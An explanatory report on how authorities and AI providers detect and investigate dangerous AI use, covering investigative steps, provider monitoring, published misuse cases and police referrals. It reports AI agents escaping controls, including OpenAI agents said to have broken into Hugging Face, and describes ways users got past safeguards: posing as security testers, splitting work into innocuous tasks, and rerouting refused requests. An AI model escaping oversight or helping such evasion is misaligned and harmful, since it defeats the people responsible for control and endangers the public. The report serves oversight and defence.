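# How Governments Could Detect and Investigate Dangerous Uses and Development of AI

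## What authorities look for and how an investigation proceeds

To detect and investigate dangerous AI, public authorities must notice that someone is misusing AI, or that an AI system is itself misbehaving, and then establish who is responsible. This work falls mostly to police forces, intelligence services and industry regulators, which handled fraud, terrorism and smuggling long before AI. In the United States it also falls to state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, who can take companies to court. Much of the evidence is in private companies' files.

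In this report, a provider is a company that runs an AI model and lets others use it, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude). Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and officials measure it in chips, chip-hours or total operations. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, not only by answering questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in its glossary as doing this with little or no human oversight, and the lack of oversight is what worries investigators.

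An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. When someone does, no provider sees the conversations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. So if a provider can monitor a dangerous use today, people will probably be able to do it unmonitored within about a year.

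### Three kinds of suspicious pattern

When people think of dangerous AI use, most picture a person using AI to prepare harm. Suppose a man spends three weeks asking a chatbot how a town's water plant stores its chlorine, how many staff work there at night and how long the police take to arrive. The chatbot's provider holds nearly all the evidence, and the police are the obvious people to act on it. If he runs an open-weight model at home, no provider has a record of his questions, so the investigation has to start from something else, perhaps a purchase he made or a report from a worried brother.

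A group may also develop AI in secret, or with chips it had no right to buy. Imagine a furniture importer with two employees that orders several thousand AI chips through four resellers, sends them all to one warehouse and asks the electricity company for a connection big enough for a small town. Training a model is not a crime in itself, so investigators must suspect a breach of a particular rule, such as an export ban on the chips or a duty to report large training runs. The people involved will not volunteer the facts, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other ways to learn them, including espionage, inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, and auditors who work inside AI companies as compliance monitors do in banks.

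When an AI system acts without its developer's permission, there may be no human suspect. For example, an agent that a software company leaves to fix bugs overnight might open an account with a cloud company (a business that rents out computers over the internet), pay with the firm's card and copy itself there. The first person to notice would probably be whoever checks the bills. This has become less far-fetched. In July 2026, according to a CNA account that September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past internal controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys properly but that then oversteps its instructions. They would fund detection of the second kind first, because AI systems already have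 the abilities it requires.

These patterns can look identical when first discovered. A sudden bill for rented chips might be caused by a thief with a stolen password, a hidden training project or a runaway agent. Investigators have to keep all the explanations open for a while, which is difficult because investigating each one requires different records, and often a different agency has the power to demand them.

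### How harmless events add up

Few details in these examples would be suspicious on their own, but the combination is. People ask about chlorine and importers rent warehouses for ordinary reasons. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a border agent's stop of a vehicle. The vehicle was on a route that drug smugglers used, its trip seemed timed to the patrols' shift change, and the agent had found the occupants' reactions odd. Each fact had a possible innocent explanation. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the Court held unanimously that the facts together made the stop reasonable and that the lower court had used the wrong method in finding otherwise. The pattern justified stopping the car, which requires much less evidence than convicting the driver.

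If each of three facts about the furniture importer (the resellers, the warehouse, the power connection) is ten times as common among chip smugglers as among honest traders, each fact multiplies the odds of smuggling by 10. Together they multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, provided the facts are independent, meaning that none of them makes the others more likely.

That proviso often fails. An honest buyer of thousands of chips also needs a building and a lot of electricity, so two of those facts together provide little more evidence than one. And if only one trading firm in 100,000 smuggles chips (the base rate), evidence that raises the odds a thousandfold still leaves about 99 in every 100 matching firms innocent.

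Authorities can flag an honest trader as a smuggler (a false positive) or miss a smuggler (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more smugglers but also flags more honest traders, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

Somebody also has to see all the pieces. The reseller sees one order and the electricity company sees one application. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in fields from cybersecurity to human rights investigation, found that no single institution brings together network traffic, billing and procurement records to look for AI systems that have slipped out of control. Roughly, the pieces lie like this:

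| Who holds the information | What they can see | Who usually acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Conversations, account details, an agent's logs | Police, or a regulator if the provider is at fault |
| Cloud company | Who rents how many chips, when, and where the traffic goes | Regulator or police |
| Chip seller | The buyer, the delivery address, the size of the order | Export-control officials |
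| Bank | Payments that do not fit the customer's business | A government financial-intelligence unit, then police |
| Witness (employee, relative, neighbour) | Intentions, and what goes on inside a building | Police, regulator or state attorney general |
| Intelligence agency | Intercepted messages, satellite pictures, informants' accounts | Its own government, and police when it can share without exposing a source |

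### The steps of a case

A complete case has seven steps: signal, flag, report, triage, legal demand for evidence, attribution and sanction. Few cases reach sanction, and some skip a step. A case in South Korea in late 2026 went through most of the steps in eight days.

The signal is whatever first suggests a possible threat. On the afternoon of 24 November, a man in his forties, annoyed with Claude's answers, typed that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. It is unclear whether a flag (an automatic mark that an account or conversation may need review) caught this message. International Business Times UK, in *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), found no explanation of how the company first became aware of it.

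Anthropic immediately sent the man's messages and user information to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is both the main US federal police force and a domestic intelligence agency. When a provider chooses to give the police information about a user, it is making a referral. Anthropic's privacy policy allows referrals when the company reasonably believes they are necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Banks, by contrast, are legally required to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like crime. A provider may also have to file an incident report, which is a notice that its own system did something dangerous or nearly did.

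Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and credibility before anyone investigates. The FBI vets tips from the public at a national centre, then either opens a preliminary check or files the tip as "information only", according to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the Korean case, the FBI forwarded the threat to South Korea's National Police Agency and asked for its help.

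Next, investigators usually make a legal demand for evidence. This may be a subpoena, which orders someone to hand over records, or a warrant, by which a judge permits a search. The FBI needed neither to read the threat, because Anthropic had volunteered it. But investigators usually want more than the first report contains, such as earlier conversations, payment details or the internet company's records, and they normally need an order to get it.

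Attribution ties the account to a person or company. Korean investigators traced the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and checked it against other details to identify a home in Namyangju, near Seoul. An IP address alone may not identify a person, because a whole household or office can share one connection. The Straits Times reports in *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* that officers arrived with a tactical unit at about 11 a.m. on 2 December to look for explosives. They found nothing dangerous, and the man told them, "I was just swearing at it as a joke."

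A sanction can be a prison term, a fine or an order to change or withdraw a system. Press accounts conflict on whether a sanction is still possible in this case. The Straits Times reports that the police have closed the case, while International Business Times UK reports that they are still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot can be a crime.

The man may not count as a false positive, because he did write a threat and anyone who flagged it read it correctly, even though there was no danger behind it. False negatives are just as hard to define, because one can occur even after an account is correctly flagged. In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account over talk of gun violence but didn't tell the police. The following February, its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

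When a provider's safeguards fail, authorities may have to deal with both the attack and the safeguard failure. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. An attacker uses a provider's model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid, apparently hoping to take the grid down. The provider discovers this and checks the safety argument it wrote before release, which claimed that users could not get round the model's safeguards. That claim now looks false, so the event counts as an incident, and the provider phones a government agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid company and gives the attacker's IP addresses to the police.

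The police then pursue the attacker. Twenty days after the first report, the agency demands that the provider hand over the complete log of the attacker's prompts and the model's responses. The agency finds the trick that got past the safeguards, then orders this provider and others to test their models against it before release.

Ortega proposed this scheme, with a 24-hour deadline for the first notice. CNA found that US federal law still had no general system of this kind in September 2026. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also exposes personal data, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers a sector-specific rule. The first steps can then all take place inside the company, and the authorities may never hear of the event.

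### Intelligence gathering, regulatory inquiry and criminal investigation

Investigators' powers depend on the purpose of their inquiry and how much they already know. The names and thresholds below are American, but other countries make similar distinctions.

Governments gather intelligence to stay informed and to get warning of threats. Under the Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations of 2008, which still apply, foreign intelligence covers the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. Some of those activities may be lawful, so officers need an authorised purpose but no evidence of a crime. They could look into a foreign laboratory's chip purchases simply because their government wants to know about them. If they find a threat, the government may freeze assets, warn the threat's target or raise the matter through diplomats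 instead of holding a trial.

A regulatory inquiry checks whether a company is obeying the rules that apply to it. A U.S. agency can open one without evidence of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had demanded new reports from companies already under an order to change their conduct. It had no evidence of a new breach, only "a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the demand and compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Gould*, an appeals court likewise said that a regulator inspecting records need not show probable cause, the solid ground for belief that a search warrant requires.

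In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court set limits on agencies' power to demand records, requiring that the law authorise the inquiry, that the records be relevant and that the demand not be too vague or broad. This power may matter a good deal for AI. The FTC could use it on a provider it suspects of misrepresenting the safety of its models. In the European Union, supervision rests almost entirely with the EU's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and they can look for risks and breaches without waiting for a company to report.

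Criminal investigators try to establish whether someone has committed or is planning a crime, and collect evidence for a prosecution. They need stronger grounds to use more intrusive methods. The FBI can open an "assessment" without any particular factual basis, but agents can then use only fairly mild methods: public sources, government records, interviews, surveillance that needs no court order, and information that private companies volunteer, which would include a provider's referral. Any allegation or information pointing to a possible crime or security threat is enough to open a preliminary investigation, which has a six-month limit that supervisors can extend. A full investigation requires "an articulable factual basis", meaning facts an agent can state that reasonably indicate a crime or threat, and lets agents use any lawful method. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

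Most checks end at an early stage. GAO found that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024, and that only about 14 percent of those concerning particular suspects or activities became investigations. An assessment that ends without an investigation may still have involved a real threat. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that weaknesses in the FBI's counterterrorism assessments may have kept it from fully investigating people who later carried out attacks.

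These categories also overlap in practice. The 2008 guidelines do not require investigators to label their work as criminal or intelligence, and a single investigation can be both. A runaway AI agent may fit neither category well if no person meant any harm. The regulator is then the most likely body to get the logs, since its threshold for demanding records is low. That low threshold helps much less with a hidden AI project, because a regulator can demand records only from a company it knows about. The first lead on such a project probably has to come from a witness, a seller or an intelligence service.

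## How AI companies detect dangerous use in their own records

Users send providers millions of messages a day, far more than employees could read, so software has to pick out the few that a person will look at.

### One conversation, from flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company looks for signs of violence on ChatGPT. Suppose the man who was asking about the water plant's chlorine, night staff and police response times had used ChatGPT. Automated tools would check both his messages and his account's behaviour. OpenAI names four main kinds, but does not explain in what order they run or how it combines their results:

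- A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as "planning violence" and "harmless". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers made from Claude models. Several can run at once, each watching for one type of harm.
- A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. That should help with a long conversation in which no single message is alarming.
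- Hash matching turns an uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal files.
- A blocklist is a list of things to stop or flag on sight, such as particular words or web addresses.

Hash matching works well for child abuse images because the same files keep circulating. OpenAI says on its *Trust & transparency* page that it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, a total that covers all its detection methods. Hash matching can't detect the man's questions, because he wrote them himself, so no database has a copy.

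If the tools flag his conversation, a trained reviewer receives it with the surrounding messages and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer might see that he is planning a thriller, or that he has asked about the same plant in three chats. Reviewers have limited access to user information and work on secure systems. They have to decide whether he broke OpenAI's rules and whether he may hurt someone, and the answers can differ. They can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules or pass the case up for a more detailed review.

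If a user commits an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off their access immediately. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal by asking OpenAI to review the decision. Most cases end without involving anyone other than the company and the user.

A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. Investigators use the reviewers' findings to rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that the risk to other people is imminent and credible.

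Reviewers see what the software misses only if someone outside the company reports it. OpenAI has long accepted reports from users and other outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the places its investigators get leads.

### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic was receiving prompts like it tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

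The senders were using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Analysts connect accounts like these by comparing who pays, where the traffic comes from, when each account is active and what prompts it sends. The accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods, and their traffic rose and fell together. Technical details attached to the requests it traced to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff there. One such link is weak evidence that accounts are connected, but several are persuasive when the accounts also send near-identical prompts.

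Closing such accounts one at a time achieves little. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' ordinary requests. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

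Payment and network details reveal little about what people are discussing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without staff having to read them. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts browse the groups on a map. The system discards groups with too few accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, the system identified the broad topics with 94% accuracy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

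When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts so that the company can ban them. One such search found a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, in which users asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

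Clio is much less useful against a lone attacker because it relies on patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues accept that it will not pick out a single case of extreme misuse. One person's questions about a particular water plant would probably be placed in a large group of conversations about water treatment and go unnoticed.

*CanaryBench* (2026) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) have since examined whether summaries of this kind leak private information. Anthropic has also used summaries to study people it had already caught. It summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then looked for what the most dangerous accounts had in common. It concluded that they no longer stood out for their technical skill but for orchestration, roughly how well they got AI tools to work together. The company expanded its automatic detection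 to look for the behaviour it had found.

### Three published investigations

Providers choose which of their investigations to describe in public threat reports. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical, so the reports are a poor guide to how well detection usually works, but they do show what can trigger an investigation.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a hacking group that was detected because of its sheer volume of activity. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate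 by itself. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at several operations per second, which no human team could match.

Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with authorities it did not name. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It could see what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did, but not what they did with other tools. A more patient group that sent fewer requests might well have gone undetected for longer.

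The September 2026 report describes a request that an Anthropic classifier blocked in May. The user wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because, according to the application, the work would be done at a military research institute.

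The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its traffic as American and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform, helped take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days.

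Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and similar work could lead to better vaccines. It had a good deal of evidence about what they were doing but almost none about their motives.

In the third case, the user largely exposed his own activity through his requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account linked to an individual in Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

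OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the progress report and found it on several platforms, in posts that almost nobody had read. Other documents the user pasted in described 300 people doing similar work in one province, using Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real posts but could not confirm the rest. It banned the account but has not explained how it first noticed the account or whether it told any government. Another investigation in OpenAI's report started with a tip from Meta, which could see the fake Facebook pages where the material was appearing.

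### What providers cannot see

OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi only because someone asked for help with his writing. The rest of the work happened on other systems. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, none of the stages in OpenAI's process takes place. The computer may hold a record, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that authorities would have to obtain the device to read it.

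Many people currently use both hosted and open-weight models, so providers still see some of their activity. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher using Claude to build software for suppressing air defences while also running a model on an internal network. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT even though China's covert operations generally favour local Chinese models. OpenAI could not tell why these campaigns used ChatGPT. Providers will probably see less of this activity as open-weight models improve, because people will have less reason to send risky requests to a company that monitors its users.

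Distillation makes this worse. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over when another company copies Claude's abilities, and that Alibaba used the exchanges it harvested to help train recent versions of its Qwen models. The Chinese police teams had reportedly tried an older version of Qwen, among other models, on their own machines. If a company releases the weights of a model trained this way, people can run it where nobody can monitor them, even though some of its abilities came from a monitored system.

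De Mello Barreto points out that a banned user can also move to another company, or use several from the start so that none sees the full plan. The biology platform automated this switching. Before releasing an update, its developer ran a test with the kind of prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Because Anthropic was strict, it stopped receiving the requests it would most want to know about. Providers do warn each other, and Anthropic shares technical details of copying networks with other AI companies and cloud providers, but a warning helps only if someone has already spotted the user.

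Relay services create a different problem, because the account holder may not know what is in the messages. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. An investigator who found a threat in that traffic could identify the fraudulent account fairly easily, but the person who typed the threat would be much harder to identify.

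Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Businesses have good reasons to want these agreements, such as protecting trade secrets. A classifier can in principle still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator cannot read the conversations later. Anthropic leaves trusted organisations with these agreements out of Clio even when it is looking for abuse. After the May bans, the biology platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero retention.

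Even when a provider keeps all its records, a dangerous project can look like a series of ordinary tasks. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. A Russian purchasing manager's requests looked even more ordinary, mostly involving price quotes and tender documents. They revealed a plan to get European goods past export controls only when read together.

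OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. In April, the company said it had improved ChatGPT's detection of warning signs across long conversations, but it has not published results showing the size of the improvement.

### How often detection fails

OpenAI's April description gives no detection or error rate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of users planning violence its monitoring catches. That share would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many such users there are. A provider could plant test conversations and count how many its monitoring flags, though invented plots may be easier to spot than real ones.

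The most specific figures come from Tamkin and colleagues, who compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model that scored conversations for how worrying they looked. The two broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations). But the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect people planning terrorism or murder, because they concern fiction, date from 2024, and treat the other model's scores as correct. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what he wanted, because the model may have refused.

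The same comparison showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because they contain many personal details, as attempts to track someone do. The classifiers also wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

Anthropic publishes figures for bans and appeals, but they cover every kind of breach, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how well the company identifies dangerous people. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from the January edition of its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from the July edition (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

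| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the rate of appeals hardly changed, but appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The 42,000 successful appeals don't include every wrongful ban, because some people who lost an account unfairly will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing. The fraudsters behind thousands of fake accounts also had little reason to appeal.

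European law may lead AI companies to publish better data on how accurately they detect dangerous use. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a reporting template that requires accuracy indicators for automated moderation, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Most services must report at least once a year and very large ones at least twice, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 31 August 2026 that it would class ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI would have to report twice a year. However, Anthropic's report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. A single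 accuracy figure for all moderation would also reveal little about how well a company detects attack planning, because a system could miss every would-be attacker and still score above 99% by handling everything else correctly.

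## When AI companies report users to the police

When an AI provider bans a dangerous user, it can usually choose whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and governments are still arguing about its decision.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's head of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers examined the account after an automated system flagged it. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

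What happened inside the company is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that some recommended going to the police but leaders overruled them. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk. No court has tested that allegation. OpenAI gave the chats to the police after the shooting but refused to show them to the province, and they are not public. Outsiders know that the chats involved scenarios of gun violence but cannot judge how alarming they were.

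On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI reported that account to the police too.

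The police already knew her well. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for a think tank, Canadian law professor Robert Diab writes that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized firearms from the household, and the lawful owner, another person, had petitioned to get them back.

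The police knew about the guns and the crises, while OpenAI knew what she was typing in her chats. The province asserts in its complaint that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, could have prevented the killings. That is possible, since anyone deciding whether to return guns to that house would have wanted to know about the chats. But the police already had many reasons for concern, and nobody can say with confidence that one more report would have changed what they did.

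OpenAI has since loosened its test. Under the revised protocol, it can refer a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She wrote that work on the new criteria began "several months" before her letter, which would place its start before the shooting. It seems that nobody reviewed the accounts OpenAI had already closed. Diab reports that the company did not promise to review past cases until early March 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the minister. Altman apologised to the town in April.

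British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Sharma (2026), a consultant who read the court records, counts it in *B.C. sues OpenAI* as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after 37 from families and survivors. The province wants to recover what it spent on policing, health care and replacing the school. It also wants an injunction to prevent a repetition, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

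The complaint makes eight claims, the main one being that OpenAI was negligent in failing to warn the police. The province also argues that OpenAI had publicly committed to referring threats and did so carelessly, that it let a user it had banned for violence back onto ChatGPT, that the product's design was unsafe, and that the company aided and abetted a mass shooting. OpenAI has not yet responded to the merits of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases, and says they should be argued in British Columbia.

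### A referral that led to a guilty plea

OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. He began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026, after their six-month relationship ended. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* quotes a message in which he said he would kill her "by the end of this month". He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. He later added her family to his targets, and he claimed to own firearms.

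OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI, which alerted the county sheriff's office six days before his arrest in May, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. The FBI also gave the sheriff's office two months of his chats. Deputies then visited the woman. She had blocked Zhou, but he had kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps. She gave the deputies screenshots of his sexual and threatening messages, which investigators compared with the chats, according to La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida que usó ChatGPT*. She had not reported him herself, and detectives believed she was afraid of provoking him.

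Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning he accepted the plea and sentenced Zhou without entering a conviction. The woman agreed to the plea deal, which gave Zhou eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic monitor, and bars Zhou from contacting her or having guns.

The referral led police to a frightened woman who had not called them, and she could prove that the stalking was real. It's harder to know whether Zhou would have killed her. No one can tell from a chat log, and his lawyer says he owned no firearms.

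The case also moved slowly. If Zhou set his end-of-month deadline in March, as the court records suggest, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office heard of him. It is unclear whether OpenAI took that long to notice him or the FBI took that long to pass on the tip. Requiring imminent danger before reporting a user makes little sense if the report then takes weeks to reach local police.

A case in Brazil is more contested. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer. Police accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

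The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The log that deputies received in the Zhou case also lacked the replies. A sentence about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot has just proposed a crime story, or has been encouraging the user for an hour. Investigators need the replies whether they help the suspect or embarrass the provider, and a provider that reports a user could easily send the whole conversation.

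### OpenAI's figures and the Southport Inquiry

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases, the Brazilian one and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, where Zhou lived.

Rijo points out that readers can learn little from the number. OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals or how many of the 200 people were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

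OpenAI's reports of child abuse material, which US law requires, averaged about 63,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026, or roughly 300 for every violence referral it made in the third quarter. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, so the company seems to volunteer information about possible violence far more often than the authorities ask for it in an emergency.

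Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, faced questions about this at the Southport Inquiry in November 2026. The British government set up the inquiry after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and its second phase is examining people fixated on violence. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Fishman repeated that the Tumbler Ridge account had not met the threshold in 2025. He said that the referral process had since improved and that experts on the company's legal team make these judgement calls.

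The inquiry also heard evidence from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of the internet. It has collected more than 30 public cases in which it believes people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, which it links to more than 70 deaths. In its own tests, ChatGPT refused 48 percent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80 percent. Fishman replied that ChatGPT would appear in many cases because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. That reasonably explains its presence in the list of attacks, but not its lower refusal rate in the tests.

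The death toll is weak evidence for a reporting duty. An attacker who used a chatbot might have found the same information elsewhere. In one of the cases, a November 2025 attack in Delhi, the engineer found some of it on YouTube. A reporting duty would have helped only where the provider had noticed the user before the attack.

### What the law allows and requires

US and Canadian law let a provider volunteer information in an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids the companies it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. However, a provider may, but does not have to, give relevant messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Only American agencies qualify, which may be one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic reported their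 concerns about men in Brazil and South Korea to the FBI. It is not settled how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot.

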